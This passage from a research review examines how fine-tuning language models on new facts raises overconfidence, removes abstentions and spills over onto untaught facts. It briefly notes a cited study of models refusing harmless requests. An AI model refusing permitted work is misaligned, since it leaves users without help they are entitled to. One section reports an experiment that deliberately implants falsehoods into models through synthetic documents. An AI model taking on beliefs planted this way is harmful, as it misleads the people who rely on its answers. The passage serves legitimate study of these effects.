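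The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (**AUROC**) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The percentages that Fu and colleagues found for self-ratings in their quiz experiment are AUROC scores.

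AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can miss overconfidence completely. For the 200 answers above it is 0.95, an excellent score, although the model is far too confident about every untaught employee. For the unseen probes alone it is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the model gave each city a confidence of 0.10. AUROC is more useful for checking whether confidence still separates taught facts from untaught ones, as it does here, with 0.99 for taught facts and 0.91 for untaught ones.

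**Excess loss** is the model's average loss on unseen probes minus the no-knowledge baseline. As the previous section showed, it equals the KL divergence between the true shares and the model's probabilities. It covers the whole distribution, not only the favoured answer. Calculating it requires knowing how common each answer is, which is easiest with invented data. Zucchet and colleagues drew birthplaces and current homes from 800 cities, universities from a list of 200, subjects from 100 and employers from 500. With the random birth dates included, the baseline averages about 6.8 nats per detail. They sum the loss over all the tokens of a detail, instead of averaging it, to compare it directly with this baseline.

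Excess loss also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or too unsure, since both raise the loss above the baseline. It is measured on sentences that already lead up to a city or an employer, so the model can't abstain. A model might therefore do badly on this measure and still reply "I don't know" when a user asks a question.

The **abstention rate**, the share of questions the model declines to answer, is the measure closest to what users see. The quickest way to count abstentions is to search the replies for set phrases. This works when the model always declines in the same words, as in a trial where Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to unknown questions. It is less reliable for ordinary replies. When asked about the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, the base model replied that the contract was not public, which might match none of the phrases.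 "I don't know for certain, but it is probably 953 Aupudl Street" would match one, even though it gives an invented address.

People can judge such replies better, but they are slow and may disagree about hedged answers. A practical compromise is to have them read a random sample and estimate how often the phrase search is wrong. The sample should include replies from before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on short answers changes a model's style and the search may make more mistakes on one set than on the other. The measured abstention rate could then change even if the model abstains as often as before.

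The abstention rate can also mislead. If the two models in the table have to give their most probable answer, both name a city every time, so both have an abstention rate of zero. A model that refuses every question scores perfectly on the unseen probes, and the problem would show only in its refusals on the seen probes and on facts the base model knew.

### Confidence that moves for other reasons

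Fine-tuning teaches a model the format of the task as well as its facts. When the answer is a city, a base model that has not been trained to give one-word answers may spread its probability over different ways of beginning a sentence. After fine-tuning, it puts most of its probability on city names, so its top probability rises even if the cities' probabilities relative to each other have not changed. Testing the model with a few solved examples in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning, reduces this effect.

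Confidence can also shift in ways that have little to do with answer quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether 12 confidence scores still rank good outputs above bad ones after fine-tuning. It used six models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and three tasks: translation into Afrikaans, questions about a given passage, and school mathematics. None of the tasks was designed to teach new facts, so the experiment doesn't measure spillover or forgetting. Each score was evaluated by its prediction-rejection ratio, which is calculated by discarding the least confident outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 is as good as discarding the worst outputs first, and 0 is no better than discarding at random.

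Of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, the ratio fell in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 significant). Much of this change may come from the models learning the task's format, because some of them were not yet attempting the task before fine-tuning. When the comparison started after one pass through the training data, the ratio still fell in 110 cases, but only two of those falls were significant.

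The direction of individual errors is more worrying for research on overconfidence. Confidence scores based on token probabilities tended to rise for most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1-8B on the passage questions, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of test items between the first pass and the end of training, and the reverse happened on 12%. Scores based on agreement between repeated outputs tended to be too low instead. On the passage questions and the mathematics problems, confidence was slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data.

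Test prompts about facts the model was never taught resemble the training data by design, and this resemblance alone could raise the model's confidence in its answers. To check, an experimenter can fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the same number of facts in the same format, using only facts it already knows. If that copy's confidence on the test prompts rises just as much, learning new facts is not the cause.

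## How large is the effect in experiments?

Zucchet and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They trained a very small model, with 44 million weights, from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, with about 32 differently worded biographies for each person. Then they measured its predictions about 16,000 people left out of the training data.

Early in training, the model learned how common each answer was. Its loss settled at the no-knowledge baseline, and its predictions about the 16,000 strangers were close to ideal. The loss stayed there until the model began to learn where particular people lived and worked. From then on, its loss fell for the people in the training data. At about the same time, its loss for the strangers rose above the baseline.

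The excess loss here is very unlikely to come from too little confidence, because the ideal model already spreads its probability evenly over the whole list of cities or employers. A model that does worse must be giving some cities more probability than others for a person it has never seen, or giving probability to answers outside the list, which is unlikely so long after it has learned the list.

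The model was still less confident about people who were not in its training data than about those who were. Its top probability was lower on average and its entropy was higher, so someone with access to the probabilities could detect some of the invented answers. Zucchet and colleagues plotted these results without stating the values, so the timing of the effect is clearer than its size.

They call this test preliminary and ran it only once per setting, though the result changed little when they gradually enlarged the population during training. The model was also trained only on biographies, and it wasn't trained to abstain when it lacked an answer. A commercial model is trained on text about millions of real people and has usually been trained to abstain. Either difference could make the effect larger or smaller.

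The overconfidence may also slow later learning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it began by giving confident wrong answers about them. They argue that it needed many training steps to correct these answers and forgot much about the original people in the meantime.

### Abstention on questions with no answer

Fine-tuning can also drastically change what a model replies. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, a revised version of *Don't Make It Up*, tested whether fine-tuned models still admit that they don't know something. They used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets:

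- 400 questions about 20 contracts from PISTOL
- 4,000 questions about 200 authors from TOFU
- questions about news events from January to June 2025, after both models' original data end

They then asked 187 questions about things GPT-4 had made up, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". They had already checked that the base models' replies to questions about such things admitted a lack of knowledge. Twenty people judged the replies. A reply counted as an abstention only if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the subject of the question, so a bare "I don't know" did not count. The table gives the share of replies that met both conditions.

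| Taught data | Full fine-tuning, either model | LoRA, Llama | LoRA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Authors | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.152 |
| News | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

After full fine-tuning, neither model abstained on any of the 187 questions. A separate search for common expressions of ignorance also found none, so strict judging doesn't explain the result. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because a model with a 2% chance of abstaining on each question would answer all 187 only about one time in 44.

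LoRA preserved a little abstention, mostly in the models that learned about authors. Those models had ten times as many questions to learn as the ones that learned about contracts, so the amount of new material can't be the main cause of the loss. (The training method that Shen and colleagues propose preserved nearly all of the abstention, and a later section describes it.)

The test questions made abstaining easy, since words like "imaginary" and "mythical" reveal that the model should abstain. Shen and colleagues also tested the models trained on contracts with questions about the invented authors, and the models trained on the invented authors with questions about contracts. These questions contain no such hints, and the methods they compared with their own did worse on them.

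Shen and colleagues did not grade their questions by similarity to the taught facts, and some had little in common with them, such as a question about an imaginary sport when the model had been taught a delivery address. Their scores therefore measure a general drop in abstention more directly than they measure overconfidence about similar, untaught facts. A model that never abstains will presumably not abstain on similar facts either, but the scores don't show whether those are affected more than other questions. For similar facts, Shen and colleagues give only examples, such as the invented address "953 Aupudl Street".

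They also asked about a real event, the death that Kevin Farrell, a Catholic cardinal, announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis's, but the base model's training data ends before then, and it replied that it knew of no such announcement. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the model replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy". The LoRA version replied "Ringo Starr's".

The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on facts that the base model already knew, so the drop in abstention might come from practice at answering questions rather than from the new facts. It also recorded replies without their probabilities, so it shows that the model abstained less often, but not that it was overconfident in the strict sense of assigning its answers too much probability.

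### One taught fact and 2,431 fewer refusals

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* used test questions much closer to the taught facts. The researchers took 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and sorted them with a simplified version of SLiCK. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered 14,373 of them correctly. The researchers used LoRA to teach the model between 1 and 3,000 of these unknown facts, then asked all 21,036 questions again. When they taught 500 facts or fewer, about two thirds of the test questions were about similar facts that the model neither knew nor had been taught.

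The table gives the number of questions the model refused to answer and the number of different answers it gave. There are more answers than questions because the researchers asked each question with ten different prompts.

| Taught facts | Refusals | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3,189 | 48,136 |
| 1 | 758 | 48,084 |
| 1, plus 10 that the model already knew | 0 | 43,766 |
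| 10 | 0 | 22,804 |
| 50 | 0 | 37,394 |
| 100 | 1 | 49,403 |

Ten passes over a single new fact removed three quarters of the refusals, and ten new facts removed all of them. One fact about one subject gives a model almost no information about thousands of others, so the evidence can't justify this drop in refusals.

Whether the facts are new does not seem to matter much either. Training on one new fact and ten familiar ones removed all the refusals, just as training on ten new facts did. A handful of questions with short answers may be enough to teach the model to always answer. The experiment by Shen and colleagues did not rule out this explanation, but neither experiment included a count of refusals after training on familiar facts alone.

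The base model was not very cautious. It abstained on 15% of all questions, and even if all of those concerned facts it did not know, it must have guessed at 78% of such facts. Each test prompt included four solved examples, which may have encouraged it to guess. The size of a drop in abstention depends on how often the base model abstained under the same prompt, so a drop from 15% to zero is the largest possible in this test.

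Very few of the new answers were reliable. After learning ten facts, the model gave consistently correct answers to 111 questions that it had never answered correctly before. The base model had refused about 23 of these. The model also began answering more than 3,100 other questions that the base model had refused, but it got each of them wrong at least some of the time. In the same run, the model went from always right to always wrong on 409 facts, which is forgetting rather than overconfidence.

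The answers also became less varied. With ten taught facts, the number of different answers fell by more than half, and one answer, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times, about 4% of the total. The base model's most frequent answer, "Animalia" (the animal kingdom), appeared 661 times. This resembles the model that gives Paris a probability of 0.95 for every employee, except that Alençon is not a common answer in the data. The effect was strongest with ten facts and had mostly disappeared with a hundred, so it may come from training repeatedly on very few examples.

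The refusal counts cover only one model and stop at 500 taught facts, where refusals were still at one or none. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was also high, at a hundred times the rate Shen and colleagues used for LoRA. At a lower rate, it might take more than one fact to remove so many refusals. But Shen and colleagues found almost no abstention left at their lower rate after training on hundreds of questions or more.

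### Beliefs related to an implanted falsehood

Some researchers deliberately teach models falsehoods, which also helps show how far a taught statement affects other beliefs. One small experiment used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on tens of thousands of artificial documents. The documents presented one of three falsehoods as true: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the claim that the result of a calculation depends on where it is performed. A classifier then used the model's internal activity to estimate how true the model considered various statements, from 0 to 1.

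After training on the claim about calculations, the larger model's average score for that claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. Its score for statements that would follow from the claim rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and its score for the opposites of those statements fell from 0.54 to 0.28. Training on the other two falsehoods had little effect on the scores for related statements. For example, the score for the wrong baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the score for their consequences fell by 0.02. The smaller model's scores for the consequences rose for all three falsehoods, but its scores for unrelated statements also changed more than the larger model's did.

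As with the false oven temperature, a change in the scores for a falsehood's consequences is not a fault in itself. The drop in scores for plain truths, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, is more worrying. The larger model's average score for these truths fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the falsehood, while its scores for obvious falsehoods hardly moved. Training on ordinary dialogues did not cause such a drop, but training on mathematical reasoning lowered the average to 0.80, so training on a falsehood is not the only possible cause.

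Confidence in known truths fell in these models, which is closer to forgetting than to spillover. Implanted falsehoods can conflict with what the model has already learned, unlike new facts such as a delivery address in an unknown contract. The experiment had only 20 statements of each related kind and 40 plain truths and falsehoods, and it measured a classifier's scores rather than the answers a user would see.

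### Why edited models look underconfident

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, report what looks like the opposite effect. Knowledge editing is a family of methods for changing a chosen fact in a model without training it again in the usual way. An edit might make a model answer that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. Hasegawa and colleagues tested three methods on ten models with 3 to 8 billion weights:

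- ROME finds the part of the model that contributes most to the old answer and rewrites the weights there.
- MEND uses small extra networks to adjust the changes that fine-tuning on the new fact would make to the weights.
- IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.

They then asked the models for the edited fact, both in the original words and in a paraphrase. They subtracted accuracy from average confidence, so a negative difference means underconfidence. On paraphrased questions from one dataset of altered facts, the difference fell in all ten models after ROME and in nine after IKE, but it rose in eight after MEND. MEND often failed to change the answer on that dataset. On a second dataset, where MEND succeeded more often, the difference fell in all ten models.

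The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct on the paraphrased questions from the first dataset. Average confidence is the sum of the other two columns. The score before editing is for the old, true answer, and the scores after editing are for the new, false one.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.205 | 0.243 | +0.038 |
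| ROME | 0.642 | 0.556 | −0.086 |
| MEND | 0.329 | 0.523 | +0.194 |
| IKE | 0.694 | 0.536 | −0.158 |

Average confidence is almost the same after ROME, IKE and MEND, and about twice as high as before editing. The model is underconfident after ROME and IKE because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. Its accuracy rose much less after MEND, so the model is overconfident at a similar level of confidence.

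The apparent conflict with the other studies therefore most likely comes from the choice of test questions. Hasegawa and colleagues asked only about the facts they had edited, so all their questions were seen probes. If a model gets nearly every taught fact right, its confidence can't be much higher than its accuracy, and any large calibration error must be underconfidence. Its accuracy on arbitrary facts it was never taught is close to zero, so any large calibration error there must be overconfidence. The same model can be underconfident on taught facts and overconfident on untaught ones. Suppose the model edited with ROME also had an average confidence of 0.556 on untaught neighbours and got one in ten of them right. Confidence minus accuracy would be +0.456 for those neighbours and still −0.086 for the edited facts.

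Whether facts are added by editing or by fine-tuning may also matter. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than its rivals, so nothing raises its probability further. Fine-tuning often continues for many passes over the same facts and keeps raising the probability of the taught answers. Hasegawa and colleagues did not test untaught facts, so their results neither support nor contradict the idea that editing causes overconfidence about them.

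Models trained on human preferences were also mostly more overconfident than the same models without that training. So a model's confidence after learning new facts depends partly on its earlier training.

### Confidence about facts that no edit touched

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that the edits never mentioned. Anand kept only facts that the base model answered correctly and confidently under three different prompts, so these were not similar facts that the model had never learned.

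The test was also of a different skill, namely whether the model knows when to trust its memory and when to trust a document. Anand gave the model a passage with each question. Some passages agreed with the model's remembered answer, and others gave a different answer, either as a genuine update or as a false claim. Anand then computed

M = log P(other answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage).

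The model's choice is confident when M is far from zero in either direction. A well-behaved model is right more often when its choice is more confident, so a developer could let it answer when M is far from zero and have it abstain otherwise.

Editing weakened the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The error rate among the most confident quarter of its choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, while the error rate over all choices rose much less. With a cautiously tuned version of LoRA, accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, was exactly the same before and after the edits. Yet the error rate averaged over all abstention thresholds rose by 0.107. Random weight changes of about the same size raised it by only 0.005.

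The LoRA model also became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. But Anand then made random changes to the model until it predicted text almost as badly. Those changes cut its MMLU accuracy from 0.63 to 0.37, yet they raised the averaged error rate by 0.088, less than the LoRA training did.

In Anand's experiments, LoRA made the model rely more on its remembered answers, whereas MEMIT, an editing method related to ROME that can insert many facts at once, made it rely slightly more on the passages. These results do not show a general rise in confidence, but in both cases the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. A developer who used high confidence to decide when to let the model answer would let more errors through, even though the model's general accuracy had hardly changed.

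The size of the effect varied widely in a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits with LoRA in three different orders, and the rise in the averaged error rate ranged from 0.047 to 0.149. Order alone made a threefold difference, so a single run is a poor guide to how large such an effect will be.

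## Why does learning one fact change the answers about similar ones?

A model uses the same weights to store many facts. The weights that fine-tuning adjusts to teach it where Clara Lindqvist lives also produce its answer about Clara Lindgren, so a change made for one can alter the other. This is easiest to see if we treat the model as an associative memory, which stores pairs of patterns and returns the second pattern of a pair when given the first.

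### Keys, values and overlap

When a language model processes a name, it computes a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the entity. In an associative memory, this list is the key, k, and the answer is the value, v. Multiplying the key by a matrix W gives the current answer, Wk. Real models store facts across many layers, so W is a simplified representation of the whole network.

Teaching a fact means changing W so that k produces v. If the key has length 1, meaning that kᵀk = 1, the smallest change that achieves this is

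W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ.

The bracket is the error, the difference between the right answer and the current one. Applying the new matrix to the taught key confirms that it works:

W′k = Wk + (v − Wk)(kᵀk) = v.

Now take k′, the key of an entity that was not in the training data:

W′k′ = Wk′ + (v − Wk)(kᵀk′).

The answer about this entity moves by the same correction, multiplied by kᵀk′, the overlap of the two keys. The overlap is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Learning a fact would leave the answers about all other entities unchanged only if every key were at right angles to every other. Each key is a list of a few thousand numbers, so only a few thousand keys can all be at right angles to each other, but a model has to represent millions of entities.

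Overlap is also useful because it lets a model that learned about "Clara Lindqvist" answer a question about "Ms Lindqvist of the Paris office". But the overlap between two people depends on how the model represents them, not on whether one person's home is evidence about the other's.

### An illustration with ten cities

A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores z into probabilities:

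P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

In an invented example, ten cities start with equal logits for every employee, and fine-tuning raises the logit of Paris by 5 for Clara Lindqvist. For an employee who wasn't in the fine-tuning data, the logit of Paris rises by 5 times the overlap.

| Overlap with Lindqvist's key | Rise in the logit of Paris | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Lindqvist herself) | 5 | 0.94 |
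| 0.8 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Where one employee lives is weak evidence about where another lives. If we start with one imaginary resident per city, as before, learning that one employee lives in Paris justifies raising the probability that another does from 0.10 to 2/11, or about 0.18. At an overlap of 0.8, the model raises it far above 0.18.

Longer training makes this worse, even after the model has reliably learned the fact. If the Paris logit for Lindqvist rises from 5 to 10, the probability of Paris rises from 0.94 to almost 1, which a user wouldn't notice. For the employee with an overlap of only 0.2, the same training nearly doubles the probability, from 0.23 to 0.45.

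Learning a second fact can weaken the effect. Suppose the model also learns that Marcus Hale lives in Lyon, and that his key is at right angles to Lindqvist's. For an untaught employee whose overlap with each of them is 0.6, the model would have given Paris a probability of 0.69 after the first fact alone. After both, it gives Paris and Lyon 0.42 each. The top probability is lower, but the two cities, out of ten, still have a combined probability of 0.83, when the evidence justifies about 0.33.

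If the two taught people are similar, learning the second fact can overwrite the first. Suppose the second person is Clara Lindberg of Lyon, whose overlap with Lindqvist is 0.8. Learning about Lindqvist has already given Lindberg a logit of 4 for Paris, so the correction has to remove that 4 as well as add 5 for Lyon. Four fifths of the correction also reaches Lindqvist. Lindqvist's logit for Paris falls from 5 to 1.8, her logit for Lyon rises to 4, and the model places her in Lyon with a probability of 0.80.

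Training alternately on the two facts eventually gets both right, but only by exaggerating the difference between the two keys. Suppose the model has been taught nothing about Clara Lindgren, who has an overlap of 0.8 with Lindqvist and 0.5 with Lindberg. Her probability for Paris was 0.86 after the first fact, and it rises to 0.97 once the model answers correctly for both taught women. That is higher than Lindqvist's own 0.94. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the model's predictions about people it had not seen likewise began to get worse when it started to learn about individuals.

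### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap by varying only the names in the training data. Every new fact assigned a place to a real country. In one version, the places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers used between a thousand and a million new facts and tested whether the model could still correctly name the countries of real places that were not in the training data.

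The model learned all the new facts in both versions. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size. If the 39-point drop came from the model running out of capacity, or simply from practice at giving answers it has no basis for, a million identifiers should have caused a similar drop.

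Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations of these names and those of real cities, and fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Drop in accuracy on known places |
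|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting therefore increases with a similarity that exists before any training. Even the identifiers have a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, though part of that may come from features that nearly all representations share. The forgetting hardly changed when Kaplan and colleagues paired the places with invented country names or identifiers instead of real countries. Training on a million places with name-like names still caused a loss of 38 to 41 points, and training on a million places with identifiers for names caused a loss of about 4.

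Their theory uses the same kind of memory as the illustration above, adapted to a model that outputs probabilities. One training step on a new fact changes W by

ΔW = η(uₐ − ū)kᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, uₐ is the direction in which the model's output must move to favour the taught answer, and ū is the average of these directions over all answers, weighted by their current probabilities. The difference uₐ − ū plays the part of the error v − Wk. It is large while the model finds the taught answer improbable and shrinks to nothing as the answer becomes certain. A known place receives this push in proportion to the overlap between its key and k, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes "Greece" more probable for Milan.

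Many new facts push a known place towards many different answers, and these pushes partly cancel. What remains behaves like a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of S, the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the known place. The model forgets the place when a wrong answer gains enough to overtake the right one, which gives

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))),

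where m is the right answer's lead in logits before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and g is a decreasing function. With the overlap held fixed, a hundred times as many facts make the typical disturbance ten times as large.

The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed and that no two taught facts have the same answer. Neither assumption holds in the experiment. Countries repeat as answers, and training on name-like places shifted the representations of known places by about 11% in cosine distance, while training on identifiers shifted them by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the theory to predict which condition causes more forgetting, but not how much.

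### From known places to untaught ones

These experiments measured forgetting, using real places that the base model knew. They included no invented towns missing from the training data, such as "Pasagamo", so the claim that the same leakage makes a model overconfident about such towns is an inference from the theory.

Interference from learning one fact can affect similar facts the model has never seen more than those it already knows, because no right answer starts with a higher logit than the others. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and interference adds 3 to the logit of a wrong one. If the model knows the fact and the right answer led each of the others by 5, it still leads by 2, and its probability falls only from 0.94 to 0.84. If the model has never seen the fact and all ten logits were equal, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.69. The model could therefore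 become overconfident about facts it has never seen well before it forgets any it knows.

Accuracy did fall more on facts that the base model knew less well, except for those it knew least. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts in SLiCK's "maybe known" category, compared with about 13 on "highly known" ones. On "weakly known" facts, it was about 15–17% before fine-tuning and still about 14% afterwards. Training on known facts alone cut it to 4–5%, which interference from new facts cannot explain. Accuracy on these facts also had little room to fall, and it would not show whether the model had become more confident in wrong answers. Testing the inference requires the probabilities a model gives for places like Pasagamo before and after training.

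### The effect of a single training step

The associative memory is a special case of a more general result, which does not depend on a single matrix or on fixed keys. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how one training step on a question x changes the probabilities for another question x′. For a small step, the answer is a product of three terms:

change in log P(answers | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

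*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines each term in the formula, which it applies to models that refuse harmless requests. G is the error on the training question. If the model gives ten cities equal probability and the taught answer is Paris, G is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for Paris and 0.10 for each of the others. K measures how much the two questions depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average change.

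In the associative memory, K is the overlap of the keys if the output directions of different answers are at right angles. For an untaught employee with an overlap of 0.8, a step with η = 1 raises the logit of Paris by 0.72 and lowers that of each other city by 0.08. The average change, weighted by probability, is zero, so log P(Paris) rises by 0.72 and P(Paris) goes from 0.10 to about 0.205. The exact result is 0.198, because the formula is only a first-order approximation. Its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Fine-tuning also takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and K changes along the way.

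In a real network, K depends on the whole question, not just the name in it. Two questions can therefore interfere because they have the same wording or call for the same kind of answer. Long replies complicate the calculation because each token depends on the ones before it, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token.

Ren and Sutherland use the framework to offer a hypothesis about why fine-tuning strengthens some false statements. Training on question B may also raise the probability of B's answer after question A, so that the model answers A with a fact that belongs to B.

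Preference training teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If it runs too long, even the preferred answers become less probable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this "squeezing effect" to the steps that make rejected answers less probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on facts has no rejected answers, so squeezing is unlikely to explain the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes.

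### Vermilion water

Ren and Sutherland's hypothesis implies that a taught answer should appear even after unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to shuffled words, each built around one of twelve keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. In one of them, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, joy is the feeling most often associated with the colour vermilion.

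Researchers trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. After training on a text about a hurricane, the model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

Sun and colleagues measured this "priming" by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging the ratio over many otherwise unrelated openings on the same theme. The ratio can be large even when a user would not notice the effect. For example, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100 but still almost never appears. The base model also had firm answers about the colour of sand, so answering "vermilion" is closer to forgetting than to overconfidence about an unknown fact.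 The experiment is still useful for studying spillover because it measures how a taught answer spreads to other prompts, which accuracy on known facts does not show.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little at higher probabilities. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

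An associative memory would also produce more priming from surprising words, because learning them takes a larger correction. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9 takes 11.4 logits, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 4.4. In a context with an overlap of 0.2, the first correction multiplies a small probability by about ten and the second by little more than two. But priming would then increase gradually with the word's surprise, which does not explain a threshold near one in a thousand.

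Priming was much weaker across themes, for example when a model trained on a text about a colour had to name a country. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on two texts with different themes together, the texts caused equal priming, and neither seemed to interfere with the other's effect. This is consistent with little overlap between themes, but a company's records would contain hundreds of facts on one theme.

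Sun and colleagues propose two remedies. The "stepping-stone" method augments the training text, and "ignore-k" discards the largest changes that training would make to the weights and applies the rest. In *How New Data Pollutes LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, 2024), an earlier version of the study, stepping-stone lowered priming by a median of 50–75% and ignore-k by 50–95%, depending on the model. The later version reports that the model could still learn the new text. Both results are about taught words appearing where they don't belong, so a model that no longer calls sand vermilion could still invent a delivery address.

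### When the form of the question outweighs the name

In the explanation so far, the model's answer about an untaught person comes from taught people with similar representations. It could also come from the wording around the person's name. In "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", that wording is enough to make an answer such as "actor" plausible.

A model combines the two through attention, a mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a very simple model with a single layer, the scores for the possible answers are

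α × (scores suggested by the name) + (1 − α) × (scores suggested by the form of the question),

where α is the share of attention on the name. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, prove how training changes this share. If the name points towards the right answer more strongly than the form does, a training step raises α. If the model has stored the fact only weakly, the form may be the better guide, and the step lowers α. Part of the adjustment attaches to the form of the question, so it lowers the attention on every other name in questions of that form. Facts about those people remain in the weights but have less influence on the answer.

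To test this in larger models, Ghosal and colleagues used questions about countries, sports and occupations. For training, they kept only questions with the most common answer of each kind (the USA, soccer and actor). They fine-tuned one model on the half about better-known subjects and another on the half about lesser-known subjects, so both training sets had the same answers and the same kinds of question. On test questions with other answers, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 37.4%. In Llama-7B, the model trained on lesser-known subjects also gave less attention to the subjects' names.

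The theory and simulations cover facts the model has seen before, some more often than others. A wholly new fact would be the extreme case, since the model would associate nothing with the name. The test measured how well models use what they know, not how they answer questions about people they have never seen mentioned.

A model is right to ignore the name when the question is about a stranger. If it relied only on the form of the question and had learned how common each answer is, it would match the no-knowledge baseline. After training on the twenty employees, it would give Paris a probability of about 0.60, not 0.95. Relying on form leads to serious overconfidence when the training answers are lopsided. In Ghosal and colleagues' controlled data, every question about a country had the answer "USA", so the form of the question predicted the answer perfectly during training but poorly afterwards.

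*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* extends the attention account to facts that really are new. The researchers invented 3,000 people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of this group and tested it on the other half. In the comparison runs, the fine-tuning questions about one kind of detail, such as the university, were instead about the 1,000 people the model had never read about. Accuracy on that kind of detail then fell by more than half, and attention to the names also fell. The model had been trained on biographies of everyone in the test, so the drop in accuracy means it forgot facts it had already learned.

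The harm was greatest when every training example of a given kind was new. Even a few new examples did serious damage if the training data had no familiar examples of the same kind. Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts this, because training on familiar facts shifts the model's attention back towards the names.

The researchers also tried to show that the attention shift is a cause of the errors by adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values. Accuracy recovered considerably on the affected kind of detail and on a set of real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so reduced attention to names cannot be the only reason for the errors there.

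Another of their tests compared the effects of wording and meaning. They trained the model on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, then measured how much its accuracy fell on variants of the task. With similar wording, accuracy fell by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and 16.6% when it was different. With different wording, it fell by only 6.7% and 5.9%, respectively. An associative memory would be expected to behave this way if the key represents the whole question, because questions with similar wording would then have overlapping keys.

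The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, fine-tunes the model first on only new facts and then on facts it already knows, which make up 5–20% of all the examples. At 20%, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. Accuracy also recovered for kinds of detail that these final examples did not include, so the improvement does not come only from repeating known answers.

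KnownPatch restores a model's use of stored facts, but it may not restore its ability to decline questions, since adding familiar facts to the training data removed the remaining refusals in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*.

### Telling the explanations apart

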